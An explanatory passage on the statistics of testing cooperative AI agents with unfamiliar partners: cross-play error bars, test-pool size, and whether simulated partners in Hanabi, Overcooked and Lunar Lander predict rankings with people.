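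$$\operatorname{Var}(\overline{XP}) = \frac{4(S-2)}{S(S-1)}\,\zeta_1 + \frac{2}{S(S-1)}\,\zeta_2$$

ζ₂ is the variance of the score from one random pair of runs to another. ζ₁ is the variance between runs in their average score with all possible partners. With disjoint pairs, the variance of the mean is 2ζ₂/S. Since ζ₁ is never more than half of ζ₂, the full matrix never gives a less precise mean than disjoint pairs from the same runs.

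How much more precise it is depends on why scores vary. If some runs are simply more skilled and a pair's score is the sum of two skills, ζ₁ is exactly half of ζ₂ and both methods are equally precise. If all the variation comes from clashing conventions, ζ₁ is zero and the full matrix is far better. Self-play in the three-action game is of the second kind:

| Runs | Standard error with disjoint pairs | Standard error with the full matrix |
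|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The full-matrix mean is therefore worth keeping, and only its error bar needs replacing. With four self-play runs, the naive error bar can come out as follows:

| How the four runs divide | Probability | Mean | Naive error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four learn the same action | 1/8 | 2 | 0 |
| Three learn one action and one learns the other | 1/2 | 0 | 0.60 |
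| Two learn each action | 3/8 | −0.67 | 0.57 |

The true standard error is 0.82, so the naive error bar is too short in every case. In the first case, the researcher would report a perfect score with no uncertainty.

With so few runs, disjoint pairs don't solve the problem. Half the time, both pairs match or both clash, so the error bar is again zero while the mean is off by 2 points. The other half of the time, the mean is correct and the error bar is 2. The squared error bar is right on average over many experiments, but that is little help to someone who has run only one.

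One way to get an error bar for the full-matrix mean is to delete one run at a time, with its row and column, and measure how much the mean changes:

$$SE^2 \approx \frac{S-1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(\overline{XP}_{-i} - \overline{XP}\right)^2$$

The mean with subscript −i leaves out run i. This method, the jackknife, tends to give error bars that are too wide, by about 45 per cent with 20 self-play runs of the three-action game. With four runs it is also unreliable, giving 2 in the three-to-one case and zero in the others. Another option is a bootstrap over runs, which has to use the same draw for rows and columns and leave out the cells where a run is paired with itself, because those are self-play scores.

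Forkel and colleagues used disjoint pairs for their graphs of how scores change with the entropy coefficient. For the main Hanabi results they used the naive error bars, partly to match earlier papers and partly because training is slow. Playing 5,000 games takes about a quarter of a second, but a two-player training run takes more than 40 hours on one graphics processor.

Their low-entropy cross-play score for two players, 15.45, has a naive error of 1.89. This error is calculated as if the 12 entries from four runs were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The high-entropy score, 24.45, has a naive error of 0.02, which would still be small if it were several times larger.

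### Do weak runs count too much?

Wolski and colleagues give another reason to prefer disjoint pairs. One of their Yokai implementations had three weak runs out of eight, and they argue that in a full matrix these runs would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings and could make the whole implementation look bad.

The weak runs affect 18 of the 28 pairs, or 64 per cent, but each weak run appears in no more pairs than any other run. Every run appears in a quarter of the pairs, both in the full matrix and when the eight runs are split into four disjoint pairs.

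If a researcher forms four disjoint pairs at random, there is a 3 in 7 chance that two weak runs are paired together, which leaves two of the four pairs affected. Otherwise three are affected. The expected share of affected pairs is again 64 per cent, but any one division gives either 50 or 75 per cent. The full matrix averages over all possible divisions, so its result does not depend on which division the researcher happens to draw.

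Wolski and colleagues are right that a few weak runs can distort the result when the total number of runs is small, but this is true of both methods. They are also right to avoid the naive error bar, which would treat the 18 affected pairs as independent even though they come from three runs. If the training method normally produces some weak runs, its average should include them.

### Larger teams

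The number of possible teams grows very quickly with team size, while the amount of independent evidence shrinks. These are the figures for 20 training runs when every seat needs a different run:

| Players | Different groups of runs | Groups counting every seating | Groups that share no run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 380 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 6,840 | 6 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 116,280 | 5 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 1,860,480 | 4 |

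The four-player Hanabi results of Forkel and colleagues use only one group of four agents, in its 24 seating orders. The naive error of 0.03 on the high-entropy score therefore measures the effect of seating, and the data can't show how much the score would differ for another group. Ten independent groups would take 40 runs of more than 80 hours each.

A team can also contain more than one newcomer. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams of M agents in which one designer controls N and the rest are unfamiliar. For example, one company's delivery robots may have to share a job with another company's.

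A test with one newcomer may not show how a policy performs with two. In one of the paper's examples, three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 a third of the time. A single newcomer paired with two strangers wins with probability 4/9 whatever it does, so every policy gets the same expected score. Two newcomers paired with one stranger win at most 4/9 of the time if they run copies of the same policy and choose independently, but they win 2/3 of the time if the designer has one always choose 0 and the other always choose 1.

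Wang, Durugkar and colleagues score two groups of agents by combining them in teams of M, trying every split from one member of the first group up to M − 1. They play 128 episodes with each split and average the results. A StarCraft battle with ten allied agents has nine splits, so each pair of training runs requires 1,152 episodes.

With five runs on each side, playing all 25 pairs would take 28,800 episodes. In most of their experiments, the researchers instead pair the runs so that each plays at least once, for example run 1 with run 2, run 2 with run 3, and so on. Five such pairs take 5,760 episodes, and the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of runs rather than its square. The researchers play all the pairs when they test with unfamiliar teammates.

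Testing five pairs instead of 25 loses little precision if the variation comes from the skill of individual runs, but more if it comes from clashing conventions. In the three-action game, pairing two groups of five self-play runs one-to-one gives a standard error of 0.89, while testing all 25 pairs gives 0.4. When training takes days and an episode takes less than a second, it makes sense to test every pair if the number is manageable. For larger teams, a reasonable compromise is to test a random selection of teams in which every run appears equally often.

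### Small pools and large pools

Recent studies use pools of very different sizes:

| Study | Game | Test partners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* | Hanabi | 2 | Policies trained on human games |
| Yang and colleagues | Melting Pot, a mining task | 3 | The benchmark's own bots |
| Yang and colleagues | Burrito | 12 in each kitchen | Selected from 24 candidates |
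| Yang and colleagues | Overcooked | 12 | Partners with particular behaviour preferences |
| Hui and colleagues | Hanabi | 40 | Four self-play methods |
| Simmons and colleagues | Lunar Lander | 60 | 15 from each of four families |

A small pool lets researchers watch every partner play, check that none sabotages the game, and carefully train a best response to each. People can also play with every partner and say whether it behaves sensibly. If the ego agent is meant to play with people, two good imitations of human players may be more useful than 40 self-play agents.

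A small pool of test partners can miss uncommon conventions. A convention that 5 per cent of possible partners follow will be absent from a random pool of 12 more than half the time, and from a pool of 40 about 13 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of including it, a tester needs 59 partners. For a convention that 1 per cent follow, the tester needs about 300.

A small pool also gives only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between partners, so the confidence interval has to span more standard errors. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean with 40 partners, but 4.3 with three.

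Using only a few test partners can also lead to overfitting. When researchers test their methods with the same few partners for years, the field gradually keeps the methods that suit those partners. This can happen even if nobody trains with the partners.

Larger pools take more compute, most of it to prepare the partners. *JaxAHT* used 10 million steps for each best response. At that rate, 20 partners would take 200 million steps, about as many as the benchmark allowed for a whole training method on most tasks.

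A large pool may also contain less variety than its size suggests. If a pool has m partners from each family, and a share ρ of the variance between partners lies between families, its P partners are worth only about

$$P_{\text{eff}} = \frac{P}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 40 partners in four families of ten and half the variance between families, this is about seven. Adding ten more to each family would raise it only to about 7.6, while four new families of ten would double it. A better pool for predicting results with new families might therefore have 20 families of two, which would be worth about 27 independent partners.

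The number of partners needed also depends on how close the agents' scores are. In Burrito's ring-shaped kitchen, Yang and colleagues' agent averaged 125.8 points with the 12 partners and the next best method averaged 77.3, with standard errors of about 6, so 12 partners were plenty to separate them. In the forced-coordination kitchen, their agent led by 25.4 to 24.0, with standard errors of 8.9 and 4.3, so the same number of partners was too small to support a winner.

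### Finding the number for a new test

Since the necessary number depends on variances that nobody knows beforehand, a tester can start with a pilot and expand the pool as needed:

1. **Decide what the result should cover.** The claim may concern one agent or a training method, and a fixed list of partners or a wider population. The tester should also choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice, here called Δ.

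2. **Run a pilot.** Ten partners from as many families as possible, with 20 episodes each, are a reasonable start. If the claim is about a method, the pilot also needs several training runs.

3. **Estimate the variances.** The variance of the partners' mean returns includes some luck from episodes, so the tester subtracts σ_E²/E to get σ_P². For a comparison of two agents, the important figure is σ_D, the standard deviation of their difference from partner to partner.

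4. **Calculate how many partners the comparison needs.** To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5 per cent level, the tester needs about

$$P \approx \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_D}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With σ_D² = 5 and Δ = 1, the tester needs 39 partners. This estimate is rough, because after a pilot with ten partners the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from half to more than three times the measured variance. It is therefore wise to have extra candidates ready. If the claim is about methods, the tester also has to check whether there are enough training runs.

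5. **Set the number of episodes by cost.** If preparing a partner costs c_P and playing an episode costs c_E, the most efficient number of episodes per partner is

$$E = \frac{\sigma_E}{\sigma_P}\sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_E}}$$

 With the standard deviations of 3 and 5 used earlier, and a partner that costs as much as 10,000 episodes, this gives 60.

6. **Add partners in batches until the ranking is stable.** After each batch, the tester resamples the partners and counts how often the order of the agents changes, then leaves out one family at a time and checks again. Simmons and colleagues used a similar approach to decide how many starting positions they needed for choosing checkpoints. They played 100, tested subsets that grew in steps of ten, and found that 50 were enough to tell typical improvements from luck.

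7. **Fix the stopping rule in advance.** A tester who checks for a significant difference after every batch and stops at the first one will find too many. With five checks at the 5 per cent level, two equally good agents will appear to differ about 14 per cent of the time. It is safer to stop when the standard error reaches a chosen size, whichever agent is ahead. If the candidates run out before then, the tester should report that the test couldn't separate the agents.

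## Do these tests predict cooperation with people and other strangers

With enough partners, a test gives a stable ranking of agents, but the ranking holds only for partners like those in the pool. Researchers usually want to know how agents would do with people, or with software that others have yet to write. Tests with people are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat them exactly, so it would help to know whether a cheaper test ranks agents in the same order.

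### Five methods in two kitchens

Wang and colleagues made this comparison for ZSC-Eval. People played Overcooked with agents from five training methods, and the researchers then ranked the same methods using three kinds of simulated partner: the pool selected by ZSC-Eval, human proxies (policies that imitate recorded human play) and self-play agents. The table lists the methods from best to worst and shows how well each simulated ranking correlates with the ranking from human play.

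| Partners | Coordination Ring | Correlation | Counter Circuit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play | | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play | |
| ZSC-Eval's pool | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, self-play | 0.90 | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, self-play | 0.90 | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | MEP, COLE, FCP, HSP, self-play | 0.70 | COLE, FCP, MEP, HSP, self-play | 0.10 |

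The correlation is Spearman's, which depends only on ranks. For five methods it is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{20}$$

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

ZSC-Eval's pool comes closest to the human ranking, but a comparison of only five methods is weak evidence. Five methods have only 120 possible orders, and one picked at random would have a rank correlation with the human ranking of 0.90 or more about 4 per cent of the time and 0.60 or more 17.5 per cent of the time.

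The self-play method also inflates the agreement, because it comes last in all eight rankings. Without it, the correlations for the two kitchens become 0.8 and 1 for ZSC-Eval's pool, 0.8 and 0.2 for the human proxies, and 0.4 and −0.8 for the self-play partners. With only four methods left, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of a correlation of at least 0.8.

ZSC-Eval's partners and human proxies rank the methods in the same order in Coordination Ring, so ZSC-Eval's advantage comes only from Counter Circuit, where the proxies swap HSP and MEP. Ranks don't show how close the two methods were, so if people scored about equally well with both, another group of players might have swapped them too. The evidence against self-play partners is somewhat better because COLE ranks too high with them in both kitchens, second in one and first in the other, while it ranks fourth in both with people.

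### Two kinds of human-like partner in Hanabi

A more direct check on inter-seed cross-play is to take methods whose separate runs cooperate well with each other and test their agents with partners those methods didn't produce. Chirra and colleagues did this in two-player Hanabi, using two kinds of bot based on human play as the partners.

The AH2AC2 challenge supplies two bots trained on more than 147,000 human games. They are strong players, averaging 23.80 points in self-play. The Will-Hanabi bot, which comes from the Hanabi community, follows the first level of the written H-group conventions and scores 21.05 in self-play.

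Each score below is an average over several training runs, with 1,024 games per pairing. The last four rows are programs that language models wrote without a description of the conventions.

| Policies | Other runs of the same method | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, original agents | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
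| Off-Belief Learning, built on PPO | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |

A stronger entropy bonus, which stops runs from settling early on private conventions, raises the score between agents from different runs by almost nine points but lowers their score with the AH2AC2 bots by about two. The drop could be chance, since the low-entropy score has a standard error of 1.54, but there is no sign that the gain between runs carried over to the bots. Claude Fable 5.1's programs score about five points less with each other than the high-entropy agents do, but almost eight points more with the AH2AC2 bots.

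Across the eight rows, the rank correlation is about −0.05 between the first and second columns and about −0.10 between the first and third. Four of the methods are language models and two are versions of Off-Belief Learning, so the rows are not independent. Even so, anyone who chose a partner for the AH2AC2 bots by inter-seed cross-play would have picked the agent that did worst with them.

In the three-action game, this happens when every run of a program breaks ties in favour of action 1 but people play action 2, so the runs agree with one another but not with people.

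The choice of bot also affects which agents look good. The original Off-Belief Learning agents and Fable's programs score almost the same with the AH2AC2 bots, but with the Will-Hanabi bot they score 5.19 and 14.87 respectively. Both kinds of bot are based on people, but the AH2AC2 bots learned from a large collection of human games while the Will-Hanabi bot follows one written system, so they require different things from a teammate. Fable's programs probably do better with the Will-Hanabi bot because language models have read about its conventions.

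### Telling the agent the conventions

Chirra and colleagues then gave the language models a description of the H-group conventions, with worked examples, before the models wrote their programs. They also tried a hybrid in which a neural network learns by high-entropy self-play, with an extra penalty when it gives a low probability to the move a language model's program would have made.

| Policies, with conventions supplied | Other runs of the same method | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
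|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid with Fable's program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The description gave instructions for one group of players. It raised every model's score with the Will-Hanabi bot, which belongs to that group, by between 5 and 11 points. It made little difference with the AH2AC2 bots, where two models improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

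These scores measure something different from the earlier ones, because the Will-Hanabi bot is no longer a complete stranger. Chirra and colleagues argue that this situation is common among people and that the usual definition of zero-shot coordination leaves it out. Players in a pick-up soccer game, for example, may agree who goes in goal without ever having practised together. A test of this kind measures whether an agent can carry out an agreement, but not whether it would have worked out the convention by itself.

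The hybrids also show that agents with similar inter-seed scores can score very differently with other partners. High-entropy PPO scores 24.43 between runs, and the same method guided by Astra's program scores 24.14. With the AH2AC2 bots, the unguided agent scores 11.64 and the guided agent 21.75. With the Will-Hanabi bot, the unguided agent scores 4.41 and the guided agent 21.97, which is higher than the bot scores with a copy of itself.

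### Strangers from other programs

For partners that are also software, the evidence is more favourable to inter-seed cross-play. In Overcooked V2, programs by the strongest language models lose few points when they meet programs from other runs:

| Layout | Self-play agents, other runs | Astra, same run | Astra, other runs | Fable, same run | Fable, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
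| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |

In the two test-time layouts, the programs settle on a convention during the game by signalling what they intend to do, noticing when the partner does something else, and then changing their own behaviour.

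Programs by different models also worked well together. In every Overcooked V2 and Yokai setting that Chirra and colleagues tested, these mixed pairs scored higher than the best earlier method had when its separate runs were paired with each other. Some mixed pairs did worse than programs paired with their own copies. Programs by the most capable models tended to work best together, and those by Astra and Fable were the best pair.

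Shared training text may explain some of this, but it isn't enough. When the researchers asked for programs that score well in self-play, rather than programs that work with strangers, the gap between self-play and inter-seed scores grew, and it was larger for more capable models. A capable model can evidently write either kind of program, so whether its programs work with strangers depends on what the user asks for.

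Simmons and colleagues found less agreement between results with familiar and unfamiliar partner families in Lunar Lander. They tested each agent with new partners from the family it had trained with, then with partners from the three other families.

| Agent trained with | New partners from the same family | Partners from the other three families |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with human-like delays | 203.4 | 266.6 |
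| PBT partners | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| FCP partners | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| A partner that learned alongside it | 242.7 | 222.7 |

PBT, or population-based training, trains a whole group of agents together. The agent trained with delayed partners ranks last of the four in the middle column but first in the last column. Neither comparison is fair, because delayed partners are the hardest for every agent, and only this agent faces them in the middle column instead of the last. When Simmons and colleagues compared it with PBT and FCP agents using only partners from families that neither agent in the comparison had trained with, they found no clear difference. The table still shows how much a score can depend on the kind of partner. An FCP agent that scores 280 with new FCP partners scores almost 50 points lower with other kinds.

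### The case for and against inter-seed cross-play

Defenders of inter-seed cross-play can argue that it is still the right test if all designers agree to use the same method. High-entropy PPO would be an excellent choice for such a group. The argument does not extend to people, who have not agreed to play like any of these agents.

The other defence is that the test is an easy first screen. It needs no human data, best responses or decisions about which partners to include, and researchers can run it in any game where they can train an agent twice. This fits Chirra and colleagues' view that a high inter-seed score is necessary but not sufficient.

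Agents need to do well in inter-seed cross-play only if they will meet other agents trained by the same method. Otherwise, a low score is just a useful warning. An agent that follows does well with a partner that leads but can fail with another follower, as in the ten-round game. If a household assistant is meant to follow its owner, its designers have little reason to reject it because it fails with another agent trained the same way.

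Wang and colleagues want test partners that resemble those an agent will meet once deployed. They object to comparing methods by pairing their trained agents with one another, because some agents may have trained with partners much like those in the test. Removing the overlapping partners doesn't fully solve this, since the methods may then be tested with different partners.

Chirra and colleagues share the aim but doubt that generated pools achieve it, because varying a pool's seeds, networks, checkpoints and algorithms does not necessarily make its members more like real partners. They therefore used only the AH2AC2 and Will-Hanabi bots as outside partners. Wang and colleagues would reply that partners trained on altered rewards can come close to real ones, and their comparison with people gives this some support.

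Bots based on human play don't learn from the ego agent during a game as a person might, and some are built from very little data. In one of the Overcooked studies below, the researchers used five recorded human games per kitchen to build the test proxies for four kitchens, and three games for the fifth, so these proxies represent a handful of players.

### Studies with simulated partners and people

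Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested the same agents with simulated partners and with people, all in Overcooked. Each introduced a new training method:

- **UPD.** Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, create training partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions. They keep the partners with which the agent's results vary most.
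- **TALENTS.** The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* estimates its partner's type during play.
- **SBC.** Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise training partners for coming near a chosen state of the game, so the partners have to find other ways to do the task.
- **CECP.** Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, train an agent with many partners in many generated kitchens.

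| New method | Participants | Methods people played with | Games per person | Simulated partners | Did people and simulated partners agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPD | 12 | 4 | 12 | Hand-written, planning, random and BRDiv agents | On first place, but not on the order of MEP and E3T |
| TALENTS | 119 | 3 | 3 | 12 agents with altered rewards | On first place overall |
| SBC | 40 | 7 | 35 | Other runs, other methods, human proxies | On first place |
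| CECP | 73 | 6 | 6 | Other runs, human proxies | On first place |

In each of the four studies, the method that ranked first in simulation also ranked first with people, and it was the researchers' own method. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of first place matching in all four studies would be about 1 in 500. So the simulated tests give some information about how well agents cooperate with people.

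These four published successes are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests, because failures with people may go unreported. Researchers usually test a new method with people only after it has done well in simulation. If it then does badly, they may change it, leave out the human study or publish nothing. We therefore can't use these successes to estimate how often a method that wins in simulation loses with people.

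The ranking of methods below first place would be better evidence, since researchers have less at stake in it. In the three kitchens that people played for the UPD study, E3T averaged 80 points with simulated partners and MEP averaged 63. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that the two methods ranked differently with people, and conclude that tests between agents may not reliably predict cooperation with humans. But there were only twelve participants, so the change in ranking could be due to chance.

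Averaging over kitchens can also hide cases where simulated partners and people rank agents differently. With simulated partners, TALENTS scored highest in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, Forced Coordination, an ordinary best response to the training population scored 79 and TALENTS scored 57. People played in that kitchen too, but the study reports their scores only for all kitchens combined. Scores in Forced Coordination were roughly a tenth of those elsewhere, so even if the ordinary agent had also done better there with people, the combined average would hardly have changed. The researchers also removed inactive participants, and the study's statistics imply that about 86 of the 119 participants contributed scores.

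SBC has the broadest result, ranking first in all five kitchens both with proxies and with people. Kang and colleagues used cross-play scores to choose two of its settings separately for each kitchen, so its cross-play lead may be somewhat inflated. They did not tune it with people, so the human result is more convincing.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, CECP had not trained in the test kitchens, whereas all its competitors except one related method had. It still came first when paired with other runs, with proxies and with people, although people played in only two of the five kitchens.

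Differences in skill between players are a large source of error, so in all four studies each participant played with every method. Comparing methods within each person removes much of that variation, just as testing two agents with the same bots does. The researchers also varied the order of the methods, because people improve with practice.

Human participants can also report how they felt about working with an agent, which bots can't do. In the UPD study, participants found the winning agent less frustrating and more human-like than most of the others, and in the SBC study they rated the winner highest for teamwork. These ratings don't always match the scores. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both of its competitors, but its advantage in trust and in how smoothly the team worked was significant only over the weaker training method. People may rarely use an agent they don't trust,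 even if it scores well, and cross-play matrices don't measure trust.

### How human-like a simulated partner is

Speed is one difference between people and trained partners. In the TALENTS version of Overcooked, an agent can act ten times a second, while a person acts three or four times. The researchers slowed the agents down for games with people, which may have interfered with the agents' planning.

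Simmons and colleagues built such limits into their simulated partners from the start. These partners respond after 140 to 190 milliseconds, need a short pause between actions and overlook small changes in speed or angle. To check the result, the researchers had twenty people play Lunar Lander alone. They then compared these people with 45 limited and 45 unlimited agents on 22 features, such as how long a player holds down a key.

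The statistic used to measure the distance between groups is zero when two groups behave identically. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The limited agents were 4.12 from the people, and the unlimited agents were 7.41 from them. So the delays made the agents more human-like, but the agents were still much further from people than people were from each other. The limited agents also varied less than people in how long they held the main engine, with a standard deviation of 49 milliseconds compared with 171 among people.

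A partner that resembles people when playing alone won't necessarily rank teammates as people would. Simmons and colleagues plan to test this with 100 participants, who will each play with all four types of agent. They point out that few studies have directly tested how well cross-play rankings predict teamwork with people. Their own cross-play averages are 251.7 for PBT, 250.8 for agents trained with delayed partners, 244.4 for FCP and 227.7 for agents trained alongside a learning partner. The first three are so close that the only clear prediction for the human study is that agents trained alongside a learning partner will come last.
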